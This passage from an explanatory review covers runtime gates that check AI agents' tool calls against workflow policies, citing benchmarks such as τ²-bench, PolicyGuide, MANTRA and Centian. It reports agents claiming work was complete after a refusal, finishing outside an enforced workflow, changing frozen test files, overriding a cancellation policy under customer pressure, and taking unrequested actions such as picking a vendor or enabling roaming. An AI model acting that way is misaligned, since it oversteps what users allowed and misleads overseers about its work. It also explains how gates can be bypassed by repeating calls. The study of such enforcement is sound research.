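Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks built from arithmetic tools with uninformative names. Every model did worst on the whole-sequence layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence checks, though it passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls and gave the right answer in 94% of runs. Its average compliance score was 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 but answered correctly only 43% of the time. Because the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, Elkoussy and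 Perez could also use it as a reward in training, which improved both compliance and accuracy in a small model.

Building the rules from one reference run works here because the tasks prescribe a single procedure. In a real business, it may be acceptable to do the steps in several different orders, and the same method would mark down an agent for using an order that differs from the reference run.

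### Which rules a gate can enforce

The same formulas can be used to check a finished trace or to decide whether to allow each call before it runs. Before a call runs, only the run so far is available, so blocking the call is justified only if allowing it would mean the run could no longer satisfy the rule, however it continued. Computer scientists call a partial run like this a bad prefix.

The rule "no payment before verification" has bad prefixes, which are partial runs that no later action can make compliant. A run reaches that point as soon as an unverified agent pays, so the gate refuses the payment. The rule "the agent must eventually send a receipt" has no bad prefixes, because the agent could always send the receipt in its next call. This rule can fail only when the run ends, so AgentLTL checks rules like it on the finished trace.

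The first rule is a safety property, which means that any violation happens at an identifiable point. The second is a liveness property, which means that any unfinished run could still go on to satisfy it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a gate that only watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the second rule because, whenever it has to decide, the run has not yet violated that rule.

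Many practical rules mix the two. "Exactly one payment" combines "at most one", which a gate can enforce by refusing the second payment, with "at least one", which it can't enforce. The whole-sequence rules in AgentLTL are a stranger case. As the appendix defines them, they have no bad prefix, since an agent that has muddled the order can always start again and perform the full sequence. Yet Elkoussy and Perez's gate recorded more than 60,000 interventions over sequence rules, so their software presumably applies a stricter test than the published definition. (Overall, a gate that blocked and warned raised compliance for five of the seven models.)

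A deadline can let a gate catch an omission. Suppose the receipt must come within three calls after the payment. If the agent has made two other calls since the payment, the gate can block any next call except the receipt.

### Checking before the agent replies

A deadline suits some duties, but many have a more natural cut-off, which is the moment when the agent tells the customer that everything is done. "The agent must send a receipt" then becomes "the agent must not finish before it has sent a receipt":

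(not finish) W receipt

This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it as long as finishing is an event that the gate inspects. The gate can keep the run open, but it can't make the agent send the receipt. An agent that never works out what is missing will keep trying and failing to finish until it runs out of time.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, analyze what such checkpoints can achieve in general. They treat messages, instructions to the user and tool calls as events. A run is valid at a given point if the procedure can still be completed properly from there, and a first deviation is an event that makes a valid run invalid. They prove that an ideal verifier, which always judges correctly and whose refusals are binding, keeps every run valid if and only if it steps in before every possible first deviation.

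If the verifier covers every first deviation, no run can leave the valid set. If it misses one, an agent can reach that point and deviate unchecked. Later checks cannot make the run valid again, because every continuation of an invalid run is also invalid.

The theorem shows what a gate on payments or other database changes will miss. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, an agent handling an overdue bill must confirm that the bill is overdue, send the customer a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, wait for acceptance, take the payment, and then verify that the bill's status is "paid" before reporting success. A gate on the payment call can check everything up to the payment, but the duty to verify the status arises only afterward, so only a check on the agent's next message can enforce it. In phone troubleshooting, the customer makes most of the changes on their own device, so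 the agent may make no database change for a gate to inspect.

Kang and colleagues also counted how often τ²-bench's written policies contain rules of this kind.

| Policy | Total rules | Checkable from the call alone | Depends on earlier messages or lookups, in any order | Must follow the outcome of another required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
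| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

A flat list of prerequisites for each database change is nearly enough for the retail policy, provided that the checker can read the conversation. The telecom policy needs something that tracks the agent's progress.

The PolicyGuide system uses GPT-5.4 to convert each policy into a workflow graph, a flowchart with a condition for completing each step. Kang and colleagues checked the graphs by hand. During a conversation, a second language model, the verifier, runs after each user message and before the agent responds. It goes through the graph from the last recorded position, stops at the first step the agent hasn't completed, and gives the agent guidance on that step. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, whatever the user claims.

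With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% in the airline domain, from 60% to 61% in retail (within the noise) and from 19% to 61% in telecom. τ²-bench's scoring is based on outcomes, so two of the researchers also listed the required telecom steps and their order. Of 160 telecom runs, 56% reached the right outcome and followed every applicable rule on that list, compared with 18% for the unaided agent and 13% for an agent with a verifier that checked only database changes.

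Kang and colleagues tested the graph and the verifier separately. When they put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose only from 25% to 33% on a 40-task telecom set and fell from 58% to 35% in retail. When they kept the verifier but gave it the policy's original text instead of the graph, the share in telecom was 35%, compared with 68% when the verifier had the graph. The graph was therefore useful mainly to a separate checker that tracked the current step in the procedure.

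PolicyGuide as tested falls well short of the theorem's ideal verifier. It relies on a language model's judgements, which can be wrong. It doesn't run before every action, so an agent that makes several tool calls between two user messages can deviate partway through. It blocks only the first unauthorised database change after each user message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the change will be made. The results are therefore evidence that well-timed reminders help a cooperative agent, but they don't show that checkpoints can stop an uncooperative one. The verifier also adds roughly $0.40 per conversation and makes tasks take more than five times as long.

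### Deriving the checks from a manual

Someone still has to turn the manual into rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. It splits a manual into linked passages, picks a few related ones and has a language model invent a task to which they apply. The model then writes two separate accounts of what the manual requires. One is a list of checks on the trace for that task. The other is a "world model", a kind of state machine that specifies when each tool may run and what changes when it does.

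Either account could be wrong, so MANTRA compares them with a logic solver, Z3, which takes a set of logical conditions and either finds a case that meets them all or proves that none exists. Z3 searches for a trace of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but breaks a tool's conditions in the world model. It also searches for a trace that the world model allows but exactly one check rejects. Any such trace means that at least one of the two accounts needs attention. A language model then decides which and proposes a repair, and the search starts again, for up to five rounds.

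In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The first set of checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify the order. The world model allowed the assignment only after the inventory lookup. Z3 returned a two-step trace in which the agent assigned the worker first. The repair added a check that the lookup comes first.

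The repaired check can still pass a run that breaks the rule, because MANTRA's "precedes" requires only that some inventory check comes before some assignment. An agent that assigns a worker, checks the inventory and assigns the worker again would satisfy it. Another round of search should find that trace, unless a further check limits the agent to one assignment. The language has a stricter operator, "after", which tests every assignment but passes a run that has none. To require an assignment and forbid any before the inventory check, a tester needs both "after" and a check that the assignment occurs.

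The method produced 285 finished tasks from about 700 candidates, across six domains with manuals of up to 16,644 words. Anand and colleagues discarded candidates whose conflicts remained after five rounds, though a human reviewer could have fixed some. Agreement between the two accounts doesn't prove that either matches the manual, particularly since GPT-5.4 wrote both and could have misread a passage the same way twice. The researchers inspected every task that passed the automatic validation and found no such misreading, but they removed a few tasks for other faults, such as checks that required an exact string of text.

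They then ran six small or mid-sized models five times on each task, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do. None of the six complied reliably. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of them in telecom, passed 57% of its attempts there and all five attempts on 45% of the tasks.

Because each check tests one specific thing, Anand and colleagues could count each type of failure. Of 10,895 failed checks, 58% were for a required call that the agent never made with the right arguments. Another 18% were for ordering rules where the agent never made the call used as the reference point. Forbidden calls made up 20%, and calls in the wrong order only 2%. The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups and correctly changed nothing in all five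 attempts. Two smaller models always looked up the order and then immediately tried to change it.

These results seem to conflict with AgentLTL's, where every model did worst on order. Part of the difference is in how errors are counted, since a missing call breaks a sequence rule in AgentLTL but counts as a missing call in MANTRA. This can't fully explain the conflict, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually made the right number of calls and still got the sequence wrong. The tasks probably account for much of the rest. AgentLTL's involve loops of up to 50 calls, which models tend to batch together, while most of MANTRA's take only a few steps and the easiest mistake is to leave out a lookup.

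## What does rejecting an out-of-order step reveal?

When a gate refuses a tool call, the agent's next move provides evidence that an ungated run can't. The agent might complete the missing step, repeat the refused call, look for a way around the gate or tell the user that the work is done. These reactions help an evaluator work out why an agent broke a rule, although some refusals block calls that didn't break one.

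### The gate's cycle

Gates differ in how their designers write the rules, but most run a similar cycle for each call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software around the model holds it before it reaches the tool. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind for τ²-bench. The agent uses the benchmark's ordinary tools and can't edit the rules or the records of the customer's approval.
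2. The gate looks up the facts it needs in the database and in its own log of earlier events. It ignores the agent's account of them, so an agent can't pass an identity check by claiming that the customer has already verified.
3. The gate compares the call with the rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, base this decision on the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database. A rule about order also needs the history of the run, because the same call can be right at one point and wrong at another. In a travel example from *MENTOR* (2026), the agent may book a flight at step 5 but not at step 2.
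4. If the call complies, the tool runs. If it doesn't, the agent receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, usually with a reason. The gate in *Soteria* (2026), for example, clears the refused call and returns the reason so that the model can try again.
5. The gate logs the call and the verdict. Sankar and colleagues' gate logs a permitted call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a payment while the result of the first one is still unknown.
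6. The agent makes its next move, and the cycle starts again.

For the refund task described earlier, a hypothetical log might look like this:

| Proposed call | Completed so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read order 1182 | Nothing | Refused: customer not verified |
| Verify the customer | Nothing | Allowed |
| Read order 1182 | Verification | Allowed |
| Pay $60 | Verification, order read | Refused: no confirmation |
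| Pay $60 | Verification, order read | Refused: no confirmation |
| Pay $60 | Verification, order read, confirmation | Allowed |

The database ends up with one correct refund, and the completed steps are in the right order. Only the refused calls show that the agent twice tried to work out of order. The first time, it went straight to the missing step after the refusal. The second time, it retried the forbidden payment before asking the customer.

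### What the log adds

A log like this contains four kinds of evidence that a test of the final state can't provide:

- Attempted violations. Reddy and colleagues' gates refused 132 calls by GPT-4o-mini, spread over 83 of 250 runs of τ²-bench's airline tasks. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, triggered a refusal in 43 of 250 runs. Because the airline tools are policy-permissive, such calls cause no error without a gate.
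- The step where each attempt occurred. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped, 411 came too early, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. (Only two rules, which the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy, stopped 164 of these.)
- The agent's response to correction.
- False claims of completion, where the agent tells the user that a step is done although the gate refused it.

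How an agent responds to a refusal depends partly on the information the refusal includes. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, behind two versions of the gate. One returned only a notice that the call had not run. The other named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With the bare refusal, the agents made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 distinct actions. With the reason, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, and the share of refused actions that they later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents given the bare refusal therefore probably repeated some calls because they did not know what was wrong.

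Even 9.1% is low, but a low recovery rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. If the policy forbids a cancellation outright, the agent should give up, which means it never recovers the action. An evaluator measuring recovery should count only the refusals that the agent could have resolved.

The number of refusals is also a poor guide to how much harm a gate prevents. The 983 blocked calls came from 1,390 runs. In the same number of runs without a gate, the same models made at least 33 forbidden changes. Many of the blocked calls were repeats. Others, such as telecom agents' attempts to use tools on the customer's own device, would have had no effect anyway.

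False claims of completion need similar care, because the agent may not have received the refusal when it made the claim. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents that manage a simulated procurement project. In one version, the agent carried out a step by writing a booking line in its reply, and the gate returned any refusal only on the next turn. With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, 70 of 86 replies with a refused booking read as if the work was complete. When the gate instead returned the refusal within the same turn, so that the agent could revise its reply, none of the 89 replies read that way, which showed that the delay had caused the false claims. A claim of completion made after the agent has received a refusal is much stronger evidence of a problem with the agent.

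### Refusals that are the gate's fault

A refusal shows that a call broke the rule as encoded, and the encoding can be wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into gate rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no agent could have proceeded. Another rule required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status.

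Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% for retail because of structural defects like these. Yu, Kim and Choi also replayed the rules over recordings of ungated runs. In a domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs that had completed the task. A rule that blocks almost every successful run is suspicious, but it could be right, since many successful runs are false passes. The replay is best used to pick out rules for a person to review.

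Reddy and colleagues later audited their gates and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time. An evaluator who counted every refusal as an attempted violation would have blamed the agent for most of the second gate's mistakes.

Software faults also distort the count, upward or downward depending on the gate's design. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, it lets the call through, which can hide a violation. Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses the call when evidence is missing or malformed, which is safer for the customer but can make the agent look worse. Of that gate's 1,702 refusals, 72 came from faults in the software connecting it to the benchmark.

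### Nine agents and one coding task

The most detailed published comparison of how agents handle an enforced workflow comes from programming. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test, confirms that it fails, and only then writes the code that makes it pass. The failure shows that the test can detect missing code. A developer writes in *TDD inside the agent loop* that coding agents tend to write the code first and the tests afterwards, skip the check that the test fails, or write so much code at once that the next test passes immediately.

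Centian is an open-source program that sits between an agent and its tools. In April 2026, its developer used it to test nine agents on a test-driven task and published the results in a post, Centian's *Done!*. Each agent had to write one small function and did so ten times, for 90 runs in all. The workflow had four phases:

- In onboarding, the agent finds out about the task and its environment.
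- In planning, it declares details such as the name of the test file and the output it expects from the test. The software freezes these into a contract.
- In scaffolding, it sets up the test file.
- In execution, it writes a failing test, confirms the failure, writes the function and confirms that the test passes.

Once the agent has confirmed the failure, the software also freezes the test file. If the agent changes the file afterwards, the run fails. This prevents the agent from cheating by rewriting the test to match faulty code.

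An agent moves through the phases by calling workflow tools, for example to mark a step as complete. These tools reject calls made out of order. The agent uses separate coding tools to program. Centian (2026), the program's documentation, describes a setting that limits which tools an agent may use in each phase. The benchmark's developer chose to monitor the coding tools rather than block them, to see what agents would do without that constraint.

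A run counted as a success if the agent completed the workflow with every check passing, even after a restart. The first-pass rate counted only runs that did so without a restart, failure or timeout.

| Agent | Success | First-pass rate | Workflow calls (errors) | Coding-tool calls (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 114 (4) | 104 (0) |
| Claude Opus | 100% | 100% | 116 (7) | 68 (0) |
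| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 119 (9) | 96 (0) |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 100% | 120 (12) | 61 (0) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 122 (12) | 169 (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 80% | 157 (39) | 108 (0) |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 30% | 163 (25) | 106 (5) |
| gemma4 | 30% | 30% | 109 (30) | 136 (5) |
| qwen3.5 | 20% | 20% | 236 (126) | 190 (2) |

Overall, 83% of runs succeeded and 73% did so on the first pass. These averages depend heavily on which agents the developer included. All 15 failed runs came from gemma4 and qwen3.5, two open models that ran on a laptop. Nine more runs succeeded only after a recovery, seven of them by Claude Haiku and two by Gemini 3 Flash. (The post states that about one run in four needed a restart or recovery to succeed. That figure includes the 15 runs that never succeeded, and the true share is one in ten.)

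Claude Haiku's results show most clearly what the first-pass rate adds. Haiku succeeded in all ten runs, as Claude Opus did, but had to recover in seven of them. The finished code and final status alone would give no reason to prefer one model to the other, but the difference would matter a great deal if each restart cost money or locked a customer's record.

It's less clear that these seven runs show poor compliance. A workflow error can mean that the agent tried to skip the test, but it can also mean that the agent misunderstood an unfamiliar tool. For example, both Gemini models tended to declare the planning phase complete without supplying the required details. The software rejected the call, the agent supplied the details, and Gemini Pro then completed every run on the first pass. These errors look more like incorrectly completed tool calls than attempts to avoid planning.

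The same pattern holds across all nine agents, with errors in 264 of 1,256 workflow calls (21%) and 16 of 1,038 coding-tool calls (1.5%). The post concludes that models have largely mastered tool calling but not process compliance. But part of the gap may be due to familiarity, because training data probably includes many examples of file and shell tools and few, if any, of Centian's workflow tools. The developer could have tested this by letting the agents practise on another task first, or by giving the workflow tools clearer instructions.

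The benchmark has other weaknesses. The tool's developer ran it on a single task and had an interest in showing that agents need such a tool, though he published the raw data and instructions for repeating the runs. No agent did the task without the workflow, so the results don't show how often these models would follow test-driven development if simply asked to. Each agent had ten runs, and the gap between gemma4 and qwen3.5 is a single run. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and five of them completed every run on the first pass, so the test can't show improvement in their successors.

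### Failing to manage the process, or disregarding it

gemma4 and qwen3.5 had almost the same success rate, but the post argues that they failed for different reasons. gemma4 seems to have tried to follow the workflow and lost its way. It set up the test file properly in every run and produced a working implementation in five. Its usual difficulty was turning the test it had planned into one that worked. In several runs it changed the frozen test file while it was writing the solution, and in others it repeated the same workflow errors in a loop. The laptop's memory limited how much text the model could take in at once, which may have made matters worse in long runs.

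qwen3.5 wrote correct code with passing tests in eight of its ten runs but completed the workflow in only two. That makes six runs with correct code and a failed process, so 75% of its working solutions were false passes. Some runs finished outside the workflow, and the agent declared them done. Its logged reasoning tended to treat the rejections as a fault in the workflow software.

Centian's post claims that without enforcement, all ten of these runs would have looked like successes. This conflicts with its count of eight correct implementations, since the other two runs would presumably have failed an ordinary test of the code.

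The post also describes qwen3.5 as having chosen not to follow the process, but the call counts only partly support this. A clean run takes at least 11 workflow calls, and qwen3.5's median was 10, so in at least half of its runs it didn't make enough calls to finish. That is consistent with ignoring the workflow. But it made 236 workflow calls in total, more than any other agent, so in a few runs it must have called the workflow tools repeatedly, mostly getting errors. An agent that simply ignored the workflow wouldn't do that, so qwen3.5 may have tried, failed and given up. An agent's stated reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted.

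A cleaner test of whether an agent disregards rules would tell it which rule its call breaks and still let it go ahead. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on τ²-bench's airline tasks. When the agent attempted a forbidden change, the software returned the call with a notice containing the rule, the reason, and an explanation that the same call would go through if repeated. The agent received 30 notices over 100 runs. It repeated the call nine times, and eight of the repeated calls still broke a rule when they ran. Six of those eight were cancellations that the policy didn't allow.

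The agent typically overrode the rule when the simulated customer pressured it. In one run, it acknowledged that the reservation didn't meet the cancellation policy, but cancelled it anyway as a goodwill gesture because a colleague had supposedly given a verbal assurance. This acknowledgement shows that the agent understood the rule. But according to the notice, a second attempt would work, and the agent may have taken that as permission. The rate of eight overrides in 30 notices therefore doesn't estimate how often the agent would try to evade a firm refusal.

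Newer and larger models aren't necessarily more responsive when a tool refuses a request. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a paper on search rather than workflows, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models usually stopped answering unanswerable questions once the search tool refused to return results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered almost all of them.

Different causes of failure need different remedies. If the developer had blocked the coding tools until the right phase, qwen3.5 could not have written its solution outside the workflow. The same block would not have helped gemma4, which needed help turning its plan into a working test. Clearer instructions or more memory might have helped gemma4 but would have made little difference to an agent that had decided to ignore the workflow. An evaluator can often tell which problem is more likely from the agent's next call after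 a refusal. An agent that tries to supply what is missing, even badly, probably needs help. If it understands the reason for the refusal and proceeds by another route, a better explanation is unlikely to be enough.

### A legal sequence can still be the wrong one

An agent can also have done things the user didn't want even when the gate's log contains no out-of-order attempts. Zhang and colleagues found this in a version of their procurement project that used real software tools.

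Each project had ten steps, such as selecting a vendor and placing the main order. At the start, the user told the agent to perform a step only on request, only after its prerequisites were complete and only once, unless the user explicitly ordered it again. The user then asked for steps out of order and changed the plan partway through. Every tool stamped a file when it ran, so a program could count exactly what the agent had done. The gate rejected a step if the user had cancelled it, if it was already complete or if one of its prerequisites was unfinished.

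In 50 projects, the gate refused 63 calls by Qwen3.6-35B across 29 conversation turns. In 22 of those turns, the agent tried again after the refusal. Of the refused calls, 62 were for steps the agent had already completed and one was for a cancelled step. The larger Qwen3-235B triggered no refusals.

So the gate never rejected a call for coming too early. Yet the agent carried out 15 steps that were blocked when the user asked for them, and another 21 that the user hadn't asked for. Suppose the user asks for the main order before anyone has selected a vendor. The agent should explain that a vendor must be selected first, and wait. Instead, it selects a vendor itself and then places the order. By the time each call reaches the gate, its prerequisites are complete, so the gate allows both, but the user has lost the chance to choose the vendor. These errors were concentrated in a few projects,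 since 44 of the 50 had no errors of any kind.

The gate's rules covered the order of the steps but not the user's instruction to act only on request. Zhang and colleagues tested a second gate that also rejected any step other than the one the user had just requested. It rejected 34 calls in 15 turns, the agent tried again in 14 of those turns, and both kinds of error disappeared.

This stricter gate depends on identifying what the user asked for, which is much harder than checking whether a step is complete. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to match each request to a step. The matching was almost perfect on the scripted requests, but its accuracy fell to just under 98% when another model reworded them. A gate that relies on this kind of judgement can do badly when the judgement is harder. On PM-Bench, a simulated week in which the agent has to notice when each instruction it was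 given earlier falls due, such a gate blocked about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

Unrequested but permitted actions are common outside the procurement project too. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Qwen3-235B made changes that weren't part of the expected solution in 54% of 114 runs. All of these changes were permitted at the time. In 49 runs, the model switched on roaming without being asked. A gate that checks only whether the workflow permits each step would have allowed all of these changes, but an outcome check can catch them.

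## Does blocking wrong steps make agents more successful, or only more compliant?

A working gate stops forbidden calls from running, so agents comply with its rules more often almost by definition. They don't necessarily finish more tasks. In experiments from 2026, gates raised one airline agent's success rate by 12 percentage points, made no clear difference to a banking agent's, and lowered one model's success rate on arithmetic tasks by 23 points even though the model complied more often.

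Much of this variation depends on what would have happened if the refused call had gone through. Suppose that a gate refuses at least one call in a share *f* of runs. Of those runs, a share *q* would have reached the right outcome without the gate, and a share *r* reach it with the gate. The gate then changes the success rate by

*f* × (*r* − *q*)

Suppose the gate fires in 40% of runs. If 10% of those runs would have succeeded without the gate and 35% succeed after the refusal, the success rate rises by 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points. Now suppose the agent's only fault was to skip a confirmation that doesn't change the database, so that perhaps 90% of those runs would have passed an outcome check without the gate. If 35% still succeed after the refusal, the gate lowers the success rate by 0.4 × 0.55, or 22 points, even though it enforces the rule perfectly.

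### A refusal also gives the agent information

The value of *r* depends partly on how much useful information the refusal message contains. An agent without a gate never gets this information, so a gated score measures the model and the gate together. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model follows the policy unaided must also report the ungated score.

ToolGuard, an early gate system, gives some idea of how much effect information can have without a gate. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had language models match each rule in an airline's policy to the tools it governs, then write code to check that the rule is followed. On average, the code passed 75% of the researchers' handwritten tests. They tested these gates ten times on each of 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy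 forbids.

With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5% of attempts, and the number of tasks it solved all ten times rose from five to 11 out of 22. The researchers also tried reminding the agent of the policy before each action, using either the full document or a short list of the rules for each tool. With these reminders, the agent solved only six tasks all ten times.

Repeating the rules therefore helped much less than giving a verdict on the particular call the agent was about to make. Every refusal came with a detailed explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the verdict rather than the block. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own study and suggest comparing informative refusals with generic ones.

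### Errors that no tool reports

The best evidence that gates can improve success comes from Reddy and colleagues' experiments on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools are policy-permissive, meaning they can carry out actions that the policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the policy forbids this because of the fare, the timing, the lack of insurance or a flight already taken. A self-enforcing tool would check these conditions and, if the policy forbade the cancellation, return an error and leave the reservation unchanged.

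With a policy-permissive tool, a violation can produce a silent wrong state, in which the final database is wrong but no tool has reported an error. Silent wrong states accounted for 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, the model in the researchers' main experiment. Running the agent again is a poor remedy because the operator can't tell from the trace which runs went wrong. However, the definition also covers runs in which the agent booked the wrong flight or failed to make a required change, and these errors don't necessarily break a policy. The 78% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of failures that policy gates could prevent.

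The researchers wrote four gates, which check whether:

- the reservation is eligible for cancellation;
- a baggage change follows the airline's allowances;
- a call would change the number of passengers, which the policy forbids;
- the agent has read a record before changing it.

The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times without the gates and five times with them. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, the gain was 12.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky set of runs. But the replication used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had tested the gates on those tasks from the start, so new tasks would be a harder test of the gates.

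The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks where a gate fired. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, or 19.2 points. They made up 52% of all tasks, so they account for 0.52 × 19.2 = 10.0 points of the overall gain of 12.4 points. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

Consistency, which pass^k measures, improved more than average success did. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With five runs and *k* = 5, the score is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

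| Condition | Pass^1 | Pass^3 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 29.4% | 26.0% |

Without gates, the agent solved four of the 50 tasks in all five runs, for a pass^5 of 8.0%. With gates, it solved 13 in all five. The agent's average success rate without gates was 29.6%. If every task had had that same chance of success, pass^5 would have been 0.2%, and if the agent had either always solved or always failed each task, pass^5 would have been 29.6%. The actual result means that the agent was fairly reliable on a few tasks and erratic on many others. A gate makes the agent less erratic because it blocks the same forbidden change in every run, regardless of the conversation.

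### One good gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution did not include the refused change. They also audited a fifth gate, on basic economy fares, which they had considered but left out of the set. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

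| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate mostly blocked changes that the customer was entitled to. The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. It's the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was just 2 points, while all four gates together added 12. The researchers give no margins of error for these effects, and differences this small could easily be noise.

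Stronger support for the cancellation gate comes from a task where the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without it solved it in at most one of 16. The gate takes the booking time from the database, so the false time doesn't affect the result. Reddy and colleagues argue that a better prompt couldn't help because the model is wrong about a fact, not about the rule. But a prompt could tell the agent to check the booking time in the database before cancelling, and they didn't test a prompt that did this.

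The researchers also tested the four gates with GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% overall, and from 33.3% to 66.7% on the tasks where a gate fired. This is reasonable evidence that a stronger model can still benefit from the gates, but weak evidence of how much, because the confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which may trigger the gates less often.

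### Why the placement of the check matters

A gate can also fail to enforce its rule by checking at the wrong moment. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to stop a banking agent from changing a customer's records before verifying the customer's identity. It uses 97 tasks from τ-Knowledge, an extension of τ-bench in which the agent works from a large collection of bank documents.

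Their first method was a controller that takes the conversation through fixed phases, from greeting and triage to verification, planning, execution and confirmation. In each phase, the model gets a short instruction and a limited set of tools. Before entering the execution phase, the controller checks whether the customer has passed verification, and returns to the verification phase if not.

The second method let the agent work in any order with all its tools, but added one rule. If the agent tried to change records before verification had succeeded, the software intercepted the tool call and requested verification instead.

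| Set-up | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Success rate | Agent's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Phase controller | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on each change | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

The phase controller was no better than having no gate at preventing unauthorised changes. Its check applies only to the move into the execution phase, and it has to infer which phase the conversation is in. If it mistakenly places an unverified customer's conversation in the execution phase, or the model calls a tool that changes records during another phase, nothing checks the call before the database changes. The second gate checks before every change whether the record contains a successful verification, so it doesn't have to infer the phase. None of the 467 changes in its runs came before verification.

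The placement of the check can't explain the whole drop in success rate from 0.462 to 0.200, because the phase controller also limited the agent's tools and added instructions. With the controller, the agent filled in the details of its changes less accurately, matching the reference solution in 53% of cases compared with 72% without it. A task succeeds only if every change is right, so these errors have a large effect on the success rate.

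The difference between 0.490 and 0.462 is well within the noise, since the researchers ran each task only once. Nor did the second gate have much chance to affect success. The model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, made an unauthorised change in only 4.3% of tasks without a gate, so *f* was probably small. (If so, it's odd that the gate more than doubled the cost per task. The researchers put this down to longer conversations.)

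Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a better test of the second gate, because it made unauthorised changes in 41.7% of the same tasks, but Lim and colleagues tried only the phase controller on it, not the gate. The controller made the agent more compliant but less successful, cutting unauthorised changes to 11.7% of tasks and the success rate from 0.250 to 0.053. Written guidance in the prompt also had both effects, reducing unauthorised changes almost as much, to 15.6%, and lowering success to 0.156.

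### Warning the agent or ending the run

A designer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Elkoussy and Perez tested this on AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings with the same rules:

- Score only: the software lets the agent finish and scores the trace afterwards.
- Block and warn: the gate refuses a call that breaks a rule and sends a warning. If the agent's very next call is identical, the gate lets it through.
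- Block, then terminate: the gate refuses the call and returns an error, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: score only | Warn | Terminate | Correct answers: score only | Warn | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
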